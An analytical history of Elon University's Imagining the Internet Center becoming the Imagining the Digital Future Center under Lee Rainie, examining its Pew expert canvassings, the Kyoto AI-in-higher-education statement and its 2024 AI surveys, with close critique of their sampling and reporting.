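# How Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center became the Imagining the Digital Future Center under Lee Rainie

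## Elon, Pew and the expert canvassings, 2000 to mid-2023

The Imagining the Digital Future Center is a research center at Elon University in North Carolina that studies how people expect digital technology to affect their lives. It was called the Imagining the Internet Center until February 2024, when the university renamed it, widened its research agenda and introduced Lee Rainie as its new director. Rainie had retired in 2023 after 24 years directing internet and technology research at the Pew Research Center.

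Pew, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington, had been the center's partner from the start. It polls the public and takes no policy positions, and its main funder is its parent body, the Pew Charitable Trusts. Elon, a private university, funds and runs the center, according to the center's current website, Imagining the Digital Future.

Rainie was a journalist at the New York Daily News and managing editor of U.S. News & World Report before he became founding director of the Pew Internet & American Life Project. His counterpart at Elon was Janna Quitney Anderson, a professor of communications, who led the center's work from its first project. Elon credits her as lead writer of most of its more than 50 reports.

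### Three founding dates

The idea came out of a visit to Elon in 2000, when Rainie talked with Anderson and her colleague Constance Ledoux Book, later the university's president, about gathering early predictions about the internet. According to the center's timeline, *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet*, the model was *Forecasting the Telephone*, in which the MIT researcher Ithiel de Sola Pool reviewed old forecasts about the telephone.

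Two small studies followed, both funded by Pew. In January 2001 Anderson and 25 undergraduates documented a week of internet use by 24 families in one neighborhood. Book then searched a news archive for predictions from 1993 to 1995 and sorted several hundred of them by theme.

In 2003 Pew gave more than $30,000 for a larger search. According to Elon University's notes on the method, the researchers first spent a month choosing 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s. Sixty-five students in a media history class then each spent several hours finding and logging predictions, and Anderson spent six months checking the entries. The Early 1990s Predictions Database holds more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people. The database ends in 1995, the year the US government gave up ownership of the network's backbone and the browser company Netscape went public.

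The center's pages variously give 2000, 2003 and 2007 as its founding year. The conversation and the planning of the first project took place in 2000. The grant and the database came in 2003, which the timeline calls the "formal start." Elon did not formally establish a nonprofit center in its School of Communications until 2007, with Anderson as director. The first two surveys of experts, the work the center became known for, were done before the center was formally established.

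Those surveys began in 2004, after the futurist Bruce Sterling suggested that Rainie ask living experts for their predictions instead of only collecting old ones. Nearly 1,300 people answered 18 questions, including people from Google, Microsoft, the FBI and the Census Bureau (Elon University, 2004). The database supplied names of people to invite and, as Elon University notes, partly inspired the questions. One question was whether the internet would enlarge people's social networks by 2014 and so increase trust in society.

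### How a canvassing works

Pew and Elon came to call these studies canvassings. For each one, they sent a questionnaire to invited experts, who chose whether to answer. They ran one every two years at first and one or two a year from 2016, under the series titles "Future of the Internet" and "Future of Digital Life." The summer 2022 canvassing, for example, was about human agency, meaning people's power to make their own decisions.

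Pew and Elon e-mailed invitations to more than 10,000 "experts and members of the interested public," according to Pew Research Center's methods page for *The Future of Human Agency*. The list drew on earlier canvassings, the 2003 database, universities, technology companies, government bodies and campaign groups. The researchers encouraged recipients to share the link with others.

The online form stayed open for about six weeks. Its one yes-or-no question was whether, by 2035, systems powered by AI will be designed to let people easily stay in control of most technology-aided decisions that matter to their lives. Respondents were then asked to explain their answers, with prompts such as which decisions should require direct human input. In all, 540 people answered, and 342 of them wrote an explanation.

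The researchers then read the written answers and sorted them into themes. In *The Future of Human Agency*, Anderson and Rainie (2023) found three main themes among the pessimists: the companies and governments that own these systems have little reason to hand over control, people prefer convenience, and the technology is too complicated for ordinary users to control. Optimists trusted in regulation and better design, or in customers who would demand control. Some of them expected more agency in some places and less in others. Pew published a report of more than 170 pages, mostly quotations, and Elon posted the complete answers, signed and anonymous, on its site.

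The researchers designed the questions to get people writing, though the percentages are what others tend to repeat. For *The Future of the Internet*, Anderson and Rainie (2010) gave respondents pairs of opposed scenarios for 2020 and asked which was likelier. They warned participants to expect difficulty in choosing, and many respondents wrote that both outcomes were likely to a degree. Others chose the outcome they wanted. For example, 61% chose the scenario in which information would flow online with few restrictions, and many of them added that this was a hope. In 2022, Pew's methods page still described the 44% who answered yes on human agency as people who "hope or expect" that outcome. A percentage that mixes hopes with forecasts is hard to interpret, even as a record of what those particular people thought.

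In a probability-based survey, the pollster defines a population, such as all American adults, and draws people from it at random, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. The pollster can then calculate the likely size of the error due to chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents giving a given answer and n is the number of respondents.

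That formula gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for the agency canvassing, in which 56% of 540 respondents answered no. The figure is meaningless because the formula assumes random selection, and these respondents selected themselves. At most 5.4% of those invited replied (fewer if some respondents got the link from a friend), and nobody knows how the rest would have answered. People also fail to respond to ordinary polls, but pollsters can adjust a sample of American adults to match the census, and no census of experts on digital life exists.

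Pew and Elon were open about this limitation. Anderson and Rainie wrote in 2010 that "a margin of error cannot be computed," and in later methods pages Pew and Elon described the results as "not projectable" to anyone beyond the respondents. Among the 2022 respondents who gave details, 73% lived in North America, 75% were men and 37% were professors or teachers, while 7% developed or administered technology. The "experts" in these reports were largely American academics with an interest in the internet.

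### AI enters the series

The 2005–06 canvassing already covered the control of autonomous technology. AI had its own report by August 2014, when *AI, robotics, and the future of jobs* (Siegel, 2014) relayed the experts' views on machines and employment to readers of the website Robohub. A report on algorithms followed in 2017.

The broadest question came in the summer of 2018, when 979 people said whether advancing AI would leave most people better off in 2030 than in 2018 for Pew Research Center's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (2018). Of these, 63% thought it would and 37% thought it would not. By Elon's count, 92% of the respondents expressed some concern about matters such as jobs, surveillance or the loss of human control, so most of the optimists must also have expressed concern.

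The press did not always keep the caveats. Fortune headlined its story *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse* (Kelleher, 2018), which is wrong in two ways. The 37% was a share of the people who replied, not of all tech experts, and the option they chose was that most people would *not be better off*, which includes things staying about the same. The canvassing itself was about as open as such an exercise can be. Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018) gives the full wording, mentions 25 respondents who picked neither option, and notes that about half the participants stayed anonymous.

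AI then came up increasingly often. A canvassing in the summer of 2020 drew 602 respondents for Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021), whose title gives the majority view. The agency report, with its split of 56% to 44% against human control, came out in February 2023. Its respondents had answered in the summer of 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and chatbots became a mass product.

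The last joint report came out on June 21, 2023. Its 305 respondents wrote their answers between late December 2022 and late February 2023, and Pew Research Center (2023) described those answers as "spurred by the splashy emergence" of generative AI, which produces text and images. Respondents were asked first for the best changes they expected by 2035, then for the most harmful, and finally how they felt on balance. Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* reports that 42% were equally excited and concerned, 37% were more concerned than excited, and 18% were more excited than concerned. The rest were neither excited nor concerned, or expected little real change.

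These numbers, from 63% hopeful in 2018 to 18% mostly excited in 2023, can't establish a collapse of confidence, because the questions differed and a different group chose to reply each time. One question was about most people's welfare, another about the design of machines and the third about the respondent's own mood. More than 10,000 people were invited each time, but the number of respondents fell from 985 in 2018 to 540 in mid-2022 and 305 that winter. In the last canvassing, respondents had to write two short essays before they reached the closed question, which may explain part of the fall.

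### The look back of 2020

Four canvassings between 2005 and 2011 had asked about life in 2020, so by the end of that year their predictions could be checked. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) chose eight of the predictions, described what had happened since and interviewed nine of the people who had made forecasts. They did not score the predictions as right or wrong, so readers cannot tell from the report whether the experts did better than chance.

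In the year of the pandemic, Vogels and colleagues called it "indisputably true" that the line between work and private time had blurred, as 56% of respondents had expected. They judged the 57% who doubted that English would displace other languages online "somewhat accurate," with large caveats. Respondents had also agreed, again by 56%, that virtual reality would make most people in technologically advanced communities more productive than working in the real world, while drawing many into addiction, but this had not happened. Respondents had split 51% to 34% on whether Western technology firms would shield citizens from authoritarian governments or do business with the censors, and neither scenario came about as written.

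Vogels and colleagues gave no clear verdict on the best-known prediction. They recalled that in the 2009–10 canvassing, 81% had agreed that the internet would make people more intelligent by 2020, contrary to the writer Nicholas Carr's argument that Google was making us stupid. They called the matter complex and included new comments from both sides. Carr said research had borne him out. The futurist Jamais Cascio, who had argued against him, admitted that he had "entirely missed" what the internet would do to people's emotions. Vogels and colleagues used the figure for 371 longtime participants; among all 895 respondents, the share was 76%.

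Proper scoring would have been hard in any case, because the scenarios combine several claims, as the one about virtual reality does, and respondents gave no probabilities. If a forecaster gives enough events a 70% chance, one can check whether about 70% of them happen. Choosing the more likely of two paragraphs provides much less information for judging accuracy.

The choice of people also favored the series, because several of the nine had held views that looked good by 2020. The authors were generous to the strategist Louis Nauges, crediting him with having anticipated the effects of mobile connectivity well. He had expected most mobile networks to offer at least a gigabit per second "anywhere, anytime" by 2020, but by the report's own figures, 15% of the world's people had no 4G coverage that year.

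Elon has claimed more for this work, and for the record behind it, than the evidence supports. Its timeline describes the authors as considering "all of the predictions for 2020," but they chose eight. Years earlier, WRAL TechWire's *What happens when one holds a mirror to how humanity communicates* (2012) reported that the center's researchers had found most predictions of the previous 20 years "prescient and quite accurate." Eight hand-picked cases with mixed results do not support that finding. The canvassings are better evidence of what well-informed people hoped and feared at a given date than of what would happen.

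### One series left

Besides canvassing experts, the center interviewed people on video at technology meetings. Elon began paying for teams of students and staff to travel to these meetings in 2005. Their main destination was the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on how to run the internet. At the 2015 forum in Brazil, a team of eight interviewed nearly 100 of the 1,200 participants and recorded almost 500 clips.

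The student teams stopped traveling after the dean of the School of Communications cut all their funding and university support in 2018–2019, according to the center's own timeline, which gives no reason for the cut. The last trip it records was to Berlin in November 2019. After that, according to the timeline, the center's "only work" was the series of expert surveys.

That left the center with a single product, which it made with Pew and which Anderson wrote with a Pew director. Cliff Lynch, who headed the Coalition for Networked Information and had answered the canvassing, recommended the last joint report to a mailing list on June 28, 2023, a week after it came out. In the same message, he saluted Rainie, who was retiring from Pew (Lynch, 2023, *New Pew Canvassing Report*).

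## A new director, name and remit, 2023 to February 2024

Rainie left Pew in the summer of 2023. *Acknowledgments* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), published with the last joint report on June 21, still gave his title as director of internet and technology research. By August 17, Pew researchers Sidoti and Vogels (2023) were crediting Monica Anderson (not Elon's Janna Anderson) as director and Rainie as "Former Director."

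By then Rainie was working with Elon on a statement of principles about AI in higher education. He and Book, Elon's president, presented it on October 9 at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, the yearly UN meeting that the center's student teams used to cover. Elon called him a scholar-in-residence. In the Internet Governance Forum's transcript of the session, *Education, Inclusion, Literacy* (2023), Book says Rainie had "joined Elon University to lead our continuing research on imagining the digital future."

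That fall Elon began to rebrand the center. According to its own timeline, the university built a new website, turned the old one into an archive and hired Rainie as director. On February 29, 2024, it presented the renamed center on campus and published the center's first report.

### When Rainie became director

Elon's own pages give different years for Rainie's start as director. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's staff page says he joined "as director in 2023." His entry in the university directory, Elon University's *Lee Rainie*, and a July 2024 news item, Elon University's *White House Chronicle features Lee Rainie on AI*, give the same year. But the center's history of itself says he joined in 2024, the year of the new name. A conference biography, Enterprise AI World's *Connect with Lee Rainie*, says he took the role in "early 2024," and another biography, *Lee Rainie*, says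 he came to Elon in 2024.

Rainie joined Elon in 2023 as "scholar-in-residence," according to the university's news story on Kyoto (Elon University, 2023). Digital Watch's *Education, Inclusion, Literacy* (2023) lists him as "Incoming Founding Director" of a new center, with Janna Anderson still director of Imagining the Internet. On November 30, he still signed as scholar-in-residence on *Six principles to shape AI policies and practices in higher education* (Book and Rainie, 2023), an article he wrote with President Book. Book introduced him as the center's new director at its launch in February 2024, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024).

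So Elon had chosen Rainie by October 2023, and he publicly took the title in February 2024. The 2023 date is defensible if it refers to the work, since the first study under his direction was under way that October. It may also come from a habit of using the new name for earlier events. Elon University's *about the statement*, which describes how the higher education statement came about, credits the Imagining the Digital Future Center with research done in June 2023, months before the rebranding began. The statement's own page, Elon University's *Higher education's essential role in preparing humanity for the artificial intelligence revolution* (2023), names the Imagining the Internet Center instead.

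### The Kyoto statement

The statement was the first public work in the new direction. Staff at the center drew the statement's themes from 15 reports on AI and education by governments and UN agencies. Book, Rainie and Divina Frau-Meigs, a professor at Sorbonne Nouvelle University in Paris, were the lead authors and approved the first draft. In July 2023 they sent it for comment to nearly 200 academics and university leaders, some of whom regularly responded to the Elon–Pew canvassings. In August they invited more than 700 people to sign.

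It has six principles:

1. People, not technology, should be at the center of universities' work.
2. Universities should promote digital inclusion, within their walls and outside them.
3. Digital and information literacy belongs in every student's core education.
4. AI tools should enhance teaching and learning.
5. Learning about technology is practical and lasts a lifetime.
6. Universities should do AI research and development responsibly.

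Book announced more than 130 signatories from 42 countries on the day. The center's launch brochure later gave more than 140 from 47 countries, including 11 university presidents and chancellors, and the statement's home page, Elon University's *Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, now gives the number of countries as 48. There was roughly one signatory for every five people invited in August. Few educators would object to any of the six principles, so the signatures are weak evidence of agreement about what a university should do.

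The demand that came with them is more debatable. Book and her co-authors called for higher education to be an "integral partner" in developing and governing AI, which meant that universities were asking for a role for themselves. Book also chaired the National Association of Independent Colleges and Universities, which represents about a thousand private American institutions and whose leader signed. Pew takes no policy positions, but a few months after leaving it Rainie was inviting people in Kyoto to sign "our petition" and help with "this campaign."

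Some of the speakers also had reservations. Alejandro Pisanty, a professor at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, said that an early draft had shocked him a little because it seemed to give universities a small role "in the corner of things," but he praised the final version. Book said the sixth principle reflected the need to guard against digital tools that "could go beyond human control." Speaking soon after, Frau-Meigs urged researchers to resist the panic about superintelligence.

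Rainie used his remarks mainly to set out a research agenda. He wanted to know which new literacies people would need, which human abilities would stay distinctive, and how people should relate to ever more powerful tools. He also said Elon was "gathering data right now" from experts and the general public. The expert questionnaire had opened five days earlier, but the public poll did not start until October 20.

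An Elon team also recorded video interviews at the forum, and the center later printed extracts from them. The interviews revived, on a small scale, the work that the cuts of 2018–2019 had ended.

### The reasons Elon gave

Book and Rainie both attributed the change to the arrival of powerful AI. In the center's launch brochure, Book wrote that Elon was expanding its research as new AI systems "begin to generate knowledge." At the launch event, she spoke of "the first wave of AI digital assistants" and asked her audience to consider how much connected people's lives had changed in 20 years, then imagine what AI might do in the next 15. Elon University's report on the event, *The Future of AI*, opens with the growth of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini over the previous 15 months.

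In the launch announcement, Elon University's *The Imagining the Digital Future Center*, Rainie said the rapid development of ChatGPT and similar tools had made people more aware of AI, and both more worried and more hopeful about it. He had made a broader argument in Kyoto, that earlier machines enhanced or surpassed people's physical capacities and AI does the same for "our cognitive capacities."

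These reasons explain the timing better than the choice of subject. The center had asked about AI in its canvassings for years before ChatGPT, most directly in 2018, but the general public did not have an opinion worth polling until 2023.

Book also gave the university's standing as a reason, writing that Rainie's leadership would "position our community as a prominent voice" on technological change. The brochure's back page lists Elon's rankings for undergraduate teaching and study abroad, so the document was partly an advertisement for the university. That is a reason to read Elon's descriptions of its own work with some care, though it doesn't make the research worse.

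The launch was a workshop for dozens of students, faculty and staff. They answered the questions from the new national poll, and Rainie compared their answers with the public's. Participants were much more positive than the public about AI's effect on higher education, but like the public, they expected AI to harm privacy. One group, mostly students, saw the most promise in health care. Another group, which included assistant provost Amy Overman, wondered how people would get experience if AI took entry-level jobs.

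### A mission about opinion

According to Elon University's *About Imagining the Internet*, the old center's mission was to provide insight into "emerging network innovations, global development, dynamics, diffusion and governance." The renamed center's mission is to gather and publish "a diverse range of opinions, ideas and original research" on where digital technology is heading, to inform public debate and policy.

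The first of these describes a subject, computer networks and their spread through the world, while the second describes a kind of material, chiefly what people think, and a use for it. In that respect, the second more accurately describes what the center had been doing since 2004. Neither mentions AI. Elon set out the turn towards AI in its launch documents and choice of studies, and left the mission broad enough to cover later technologies.

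In the brochure, Rainie promised three kinds of studies: "expert views, general public opinion, and computational analysis." The expert views would come from more canvassings. National polling was new for the center, and combining it with the canvassings would let readers compare what Rainie called "elite predictions" with the opinions of ordinary citizens. He did not explain what the computational analysis would involve. It would have been familiar work for him, since Pew Research Center's *Lee Rainie* describes the 800 or more reports issued under him there as based on surveys and "data-science analyses."

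Elon also promised to distribute the results freely, present them to policymakers and frame them for news coverage. The center would seek partnerships with "policy-makers, technology companies, media and other influencers." The passage sets no conditions for these partnerships, such as a rule on whether a company could pay for a study of its own products.

### Two researchers and the President's Office

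The brochure lists Rainie and Janna Anderson as the center's leadership. Anderson, until then the director, became co-founder and senior researcher. She continued to manage the old center's archive and to write the reports on experts' views with Rainie, as she had since 2004. Elon University lists both as co-founders and lead researchers. Rainie was still director in November 2026, according to the university's news pages.

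The center's place in the university seems to have changed more. Elon had based the old center in its School of Communications, whose dean was able to end the student travel program. The university directory now lists Rainie under the President's Office. A directory entry doesn't establish who approves the center's budget or questionnaires, but other documents also suggest that the president's staff are involved. The official news release for the launch, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the university's head of media relations and Dan Anderson, special assistant to the president, as contacts. Anderson was also the contact for the Kyoto statement. Book, the president, had conducted one of the center's first two studies.

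The center had only two lead researchers, so it needed help to run a national survey. It developed its first one in consultation with the Elon Poll, the university's public opinion polling center, which dates from 2000. The polling company Ipsos then put the questions to its own panel.

### Independence without Pew

Elon promised that the center would report opinions in an "independent, objective, non-partisan way." That independence can only be from parties, governments and companies, because the university funds and operates the center, employs both of its leaders and sends out its press releases.

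That matters little for most subjects. It matters more for education, because the center asks experts and the public what AI will do to colleges while its director and Elon's president campaign for colleges to have a say in AI. They have done so openly, and nobody has shown that their campaigning affected a question or a result, but readers of the findings on higher education should know about it.

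Under the old arrangement, Pew, an organization with no stake in Elon's reputation, had funded the surveys and put its name on the reports. That ended with the June 2023 report. In its own history, Imagining the Digital Future says that Pew is "no longer partnering with Elon on canvassing experts" but gives no reason. In its list of the center's people, Elon adds only that Rainie retired around the time of the rebranding and "agreed to take the helm." On its page about Rainie, Pew calls him its former director but doesn't give a date or reason for his departure or mention the end of the joint work.

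At least one longtime participant saw the change as a continuation. Lynch (2024), in *Report "Experts Imagine the Impact of AI by 2040"*, told his mailing list on the day of the launch that Rainie had joined Anderson at Elon "to continue their program," and disclosed that he had contributed to the new report. Elon also treated the change as a continuation, keeping the series title and numbering. The fall 2023 canvassing, the first without Pew, became the 17th in the Future of Digital Life series (Elon University's *Future of Digital Life Canvassings*).

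On its *partner with us* page, the Imagining the Digital Future Center invites joint research with other academics, "seeks additional financial resources" beyond Elon's support and directs donors to the university's fundraising office.

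## The first study without Pew and the 2024 election survey

The center's first report under its new name was about the effects AI would have by 2040. For the first time in the series, Rainie and Anderson paired a canvassing of experts with a national poll, asking both groups many of the same questions in the fall of 2023. Elon published the two halves together on February 29, 2024.

### Recruiting the two groups

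The 17th canvassing ran from October 4 to November 6, 2023. Rainie and Anderson (2024) report in *A New Age of Enlightenment?* that they invited 2,000 people directly, whereas Pew and Elon had usually invited more than 10,000. The names came from Elon's earlier studies, including the database of 1990s predictions, but more than half were new to the list that fall. Recipients could again share the link.

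At least one question was answered by 328 people, at most 16% of those invited. The last canvassing with Pew had a response rate of 3%, but its invitation list was longer, and it drew slightly fewer respondents. This time 251 people answered multiple-choice questions and 166 answered the main essay question, which asked how life will have changed by 2040 and what people are most likely to gain and lose. Rainie and Anderson put the essay after all the multiple-choice questions, whereas the last joint canvassing had started with the essays.

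Of the respondents who gave a location, 62% were in North America. Of those who gave a main area of interest, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% were research scientists, 14% were futurists or consultants, and 9% developed or administered technology.

For the public half, Ipsos surveyed 1,021 American adults from October 20 to 22 on its KnowledgePanel, a standing online survey panel. Ipsos (2023) recruits members by inviting people at home addresses drawn at random from the US Postal Service's list, rather than letting them sign up on their own, and it gives a device and an internet connection to households that have none. Members complete three or four surveys a month on average, however, so they are practiced respondents.

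After a survey, Ipsos weights the answers so that the sample matches Census Bureau figures on characteristics such as age, sex, race and income. If young men, for example, make up a smaller share of the sample than of the population, each young man's answer counts for a little more. The center explains this step on its methodology page only by linking to an Ipsos document about a different survey.

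The main question for both groups was what impact AI will have by 2040 on various aspects of life. Experts rated 25 aspects, and the public rated 15 of those. The answers ranged from "far more positive than negative" to "far more negative than positive," with "little or no impact" as a further choice. The public poll opened with a definition of AI as computer technology that does things humans typically do, such as understanding language. Only 32% of those polled said they had heard or read a lot about AI.

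### Comparing experts with the public

The center's comparison chart shows the share of each group expecting mostly negative effects. By that measure, experts were more worried than the public about most things, but less worried about jobs. However, only the public could answer "not sure." Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (2024) includes the "not sure" figures. The last column below shows the public's shares recalculated without those answers and without the 1% or 2% who gave no answer.

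| Effect of AI by 2040 on | Experts: mostly negative | Public: mostly negative | Public: not sure | Public with an opinion: mostly negative (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 79% | 66% | 17% | 80% |
| Wealth inequality | 70% | 37% | 30% | 54% |
| Politics and elections | 67% | 51% | 24% | 69% |
| Employment | 43% | 55% | 18% | 69% |

The gap disappears on privacy and politics, halves on wealth inequality, and more than doubles on employment. The recalculation is flawed too, because nobody knows what the unsure people would have said if pressed, or how many experts would have chosen "not sure" if they could. But it suggests that much of the apparent difference on privacy and politics came from the answer options.

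The wording of the item on wealth is also a problem. Respondents had to say whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on "reducing wealth inequalities in society," and someone reading quickly could easily take a "negative" impact to mean less inequality. The center's chart shortens the item to "wealth inequalities in society," so its readers can't see the problem.

Even allowing for all this, these experts were less worried about employment than the public was. They were also much more hopeful about day-to-day work tasks, with 72% expecting mostly positive effects, against 31% of the public. They were more hopeful about colleges and universities too, by 51% to 24%, which is less surprising because many of them were professors.

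Expertise may explain why the experts and the public differed, but so may education. In the public poll, 46% of college graduates expected mostly positive effects on work tasks, compared with 21% of people with a high school education or less. Graduates were also more negative than the less educated about privacy, politics and inequality. In each case, graduates differed from other Americans in the same direction as the experts did. A fairer test of expertise would compare US-based experts with American graduates.

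Elon's news release opened with the "serious concerns" that experts and the public share, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center listed privacy, jobs, politics and civility among them. Both groups did have these concerns, but on 7 of the 15 topics both groups assessed, more experts expected mostly good effects than mostly bad ones. Among the public, this was true only of health care and work tasks. The experts expected AI to do a lot of good in some areas and a lot of harm in others.

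The published expert results also contain mistakes. The criminal justice row adds up to 128% and the health care row to 107%, far more than rounding can explain. In the white paper on the canvassing, *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, Rainie and Anderson (2024) write that "most experts" were more concerned than not about employment, but the figure was 43%.

### The margin of error, and where there isn't one

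The center gives the poll's margin of error as 3.2 percentage points. The usual formula for a simple random sample of 1,021 people, 1.96 × √(0.25/1,021), gives about 3.1 points for an answer that half of them choose. The difference comes from weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others' and makes the sample slightly less precise than its size suggests. Pollsters express this loss of precision as a "design effect" and multiply the simple margin by its square root. A margin of 3.2 points implies a small design effect of about 1.09.

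In the sample, 51% expected AI to be mostly bad for politics and elections, so the true share of American adults was probably between 48% and 54%. The news release said "more than half of Americans" expected this, which the poll makes likely but doesn't establish.

The margin of error covers only error due to chance, not error from confusing questions or from differences between people who agree to join a panel and people who don't.

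Like those before it, the canvassing has no margin of error, which matters most for the report's closest result, on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Imagining the Digital Future Center described AGI as computing that could perform any intellectual task a human can, or even surpass human intelligence.

Rainie and Anderson asked how likely it was that AGI "could pose an existential risk to humanity," probably after 2040. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports that 48% thought this very or somewhat likely and 47% thought it very or somewhat unlikely. (The methodology page gives 46% for the second figure.) About 250 people answered most of the multiple-choice questions, but only 231 answered the ones on AGI. Allowing for rounding, the one-point gap represents between one and four respondents, so a few more skeptical respondents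 would have reversed the result.

The wording makes even the split hard to interpret. Two respondents who put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% could reasonably give opposite answers, one saying it was "very likely" that AGI *could* pose such a risk and the other saying it was unlikely. The 48% is therefore not the share who expected a disaster, and it can't be converted into a probability that one will happen.

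The experts also divided on whether scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, with 45% saying this was likely, 49% saying it was unlikely, and 6% saying they didn't know. An expert could expect AGI by 2030 and still answer "unlikely" if they thought researchers would disagree in 2040 about whether it had been achieved. When asked how they felt about the advances they expected, 37% were more concerned than excited, about 17% were more excited than concerned, and 39% were equally concerned and excited.

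All of these answers date from the fall of 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They don't show what the same people would answer now. Rainie and Anderson didn't ask respondents to write about AGI, so the reasons behind the numbers are mostly missing.

### What the experts wrote

The essays fill most of the report. Two people read and sorted them without using AI, and found five themes:

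1. People will have to reimagine what it means to be human, as they come to treat AI systems as equals or companions.
2. Societies must restructure or replace their political and economic institutions, and distribute wealth and power more equally.
3. AI could leave people enfeebled, with weaker critical thinking, fewer close relationships and, if jobs disappear, less sense of purpose.
4. The main danger is people, not the technology: companies after profit, criminals and authoritarian governments.
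5. AI will bring major benefits, especially in medicine, education, business and research.

The fourth theme helps explain the AGI results. Many of these respondents expected AI to magnify existing harms. Machines escaping human control wasn't their main worry, even if they thought it possible.

William L. Schrader, a co-founder of the early internet provider PSINet, wrote one of the most pessimistic answers. He expected AI to make the rich richer and the poor poorer, and he expected fascists to dominate nearly all governments. He thought billions of people could die within a few decades from conflict, pandemics and global warming, all of which AI would make worse.

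Jerome C. Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures research group, described almost the opposite world. In it, AI and robots would work around the clock without pay and lower the cost of food, transport, energy and medicine. Governments could then offer free health care and education up to the PhD, and people would no longer need a job to earn a living or respect themselves.

Schrader and Glenn disagree less directly than it seems, because Schrader was making a forecast, while Glenn began with "ideally" and was describing what could happen if people managed AI wisely. As in earlier canvassings, the prompt did not separate hopes from predictions.

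Rainie and Anderson describe the themes with phrases like "a large share" and "some," without counting how many people raised each one. Anderson said in the news release that a large share of the experts had mentioned gains briefly and written mostly about losses. The group's multiple-choice answers were more positive than the essays. On 14 of the 25 topics, more experts expected mostly positive effects than mostly negative ones, although on civic life the difference was one point. The more worried experts may have been more likely to write, or worries may take longer to explain.

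### Do invited volunteers think alike?

The 328 respondents were selected in several stages. Elon chose whom to invite, mostly people who already worked on or wrote about digital technology and its effects on society. About one in six took part, and about half of those wrote something. People who find this kind of exercise worthwhile may share an outlook that other experts don't, and even a careful reading of their essays would not reveal that difference.

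Some respondents also take part repeatedly, as Vogels and colleagues acknowledged in 2020. Cascio, whose old forecasts they had revisited, and Lynch were among those who signed an essay in 2023.

Some evidence suggests that the respondents did not share a single outlook. More than half of the people invited were new to the list, and the respondents split evenly on AGI. But people can disagree about AGI and still share other assumptions. Many respondents complained in their essays that profit-seeking companies are the real problem, and only 3% of those who gave an area of interest were entrepreneurs or business leaders. If more people from AI companies had taken part, the fourth theme might well have been different. To find out, the center would have to define a population, such as everyone who published at the main AI conferences in a given year, and sample it at random.

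Rainie and Anderson call the work a "nonscientific canvassing (based on a nonrandom sample)" and repeat the label under their charts. They correctly give no margin of error. In a conference talk, the pollster Gary Langer quoted the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) as calling such margins for self-selected samples "misleading" (Langer 2026).

The methodology page for the 2040 report, published after the break with Pew, has no equivalent of the useful "not projectable" warning that the Pew Research Center had given as recently as the previous canvassing. Readers who know what pollsters mean by "nonscientific" will still conclude that the results are not projectable, but most readers of a news story about "technology experts" will not.

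### The 2024 election survey

The center's next study, published on May 15, 2024, was a national survey of the public and did not include experts. It covered AI and that year's presidential election, and Ipsos conducted it from April 19 to 21 among 1,020 adults on the same panel. The Elon Poll, a consultant on the October survey, was now a full partner. Its director, the political scientist Jason Husser, wrote the report with Rainie, and the two centers wrote the questionnaire together, according to the student outlet Elon News Network (2024).

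The Imagining the Digital Future Center also described its method better, listing the characteristics used for weighting and giving the design effect, 1.08, alongside the margin of error of 3.2 points. Pollsters are supposed to state whether their margin accounts for the design effect, according to AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026).

*AI & Politics '24* (Rainie and Husser, 2024) found that 78% of Americans thought at least one of three abuses of AI was likely to affect the outcome of the election. Of those surveyed, 73% expected an effect from the manipulation of social media, 70% from AI-generated fake information, video or audio, and 62% from the use of AI to persuade some people not to vote. Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned.

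The opening sentence of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's own web summary, *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024), wrongly gives 78% as the share who expected all three abuses. The correct share was "more than half." Rainie and Husser also describe the separate figures somewhat loosely. The survey asked whether these uses of AI would *affect* the outcome, but they sometimes write that people expected AI to "be used" to influence it, which is a much weaker claim. Respondents may have confused the two as well.

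Asked about AI's overall effect on the election process, 39% of respondents expected it to hurt, 5% expected it to help, 17% expected not much effect, and 37% weren't sure. These answers probably reflect the public mood better than the 78% does, because the question let people say that they didn't know or that AI wouldn't matter much.

Rainie and Husser also reported that 93% of respondents wanted some penalty for candidates who maliciously faked photos, video or audio. The question began "If it were proven," specified that the act was malicious and intentional, and offered no "not sure" option, so a very high number was almost guaranteed. The choice of penalty is more informative. Removal or exclusion from office was picked by 46%, criminal prosecution by 36% and a serious fine by 12%. Respondents could pick only one, so the 36% probably understates support for prosecution, since many who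 wanted a candidate barred from office might also have wanted a trial.

People trusted themselves to spot fakes more than they trusted others. For photos, 42% were confident in their own ability and 15% were confident in most voters' ability. The survey didn't show anyone a fake, so these figures measure confidence, not skill. Husser suggested in Elon University Poll's *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* that voters who knew the risks might become more careful with political information, or lose trust in institutions and withdraw.

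Rainie and Husser wrote that 23% of adults had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, but this figure needed more caution because it is probably too low. The topline, the published list of exact questions and total percentages, shows that in Elon University Poll's *AI and elections, politics and democracy* (2024), the chatbot question went only to the 56% who said they interacted with AI at least a few times a month. Of these, 41% said yes, which is 23% of the full sample. Anyone who had tried ChatGPT once or twice but seldom used AI was not asked and was counted as a non-user. The chart in the main report describes the group asked differently, as those who had heard at least a little about AI. That group was 90% of the sample, which would have made the share of users 37%.

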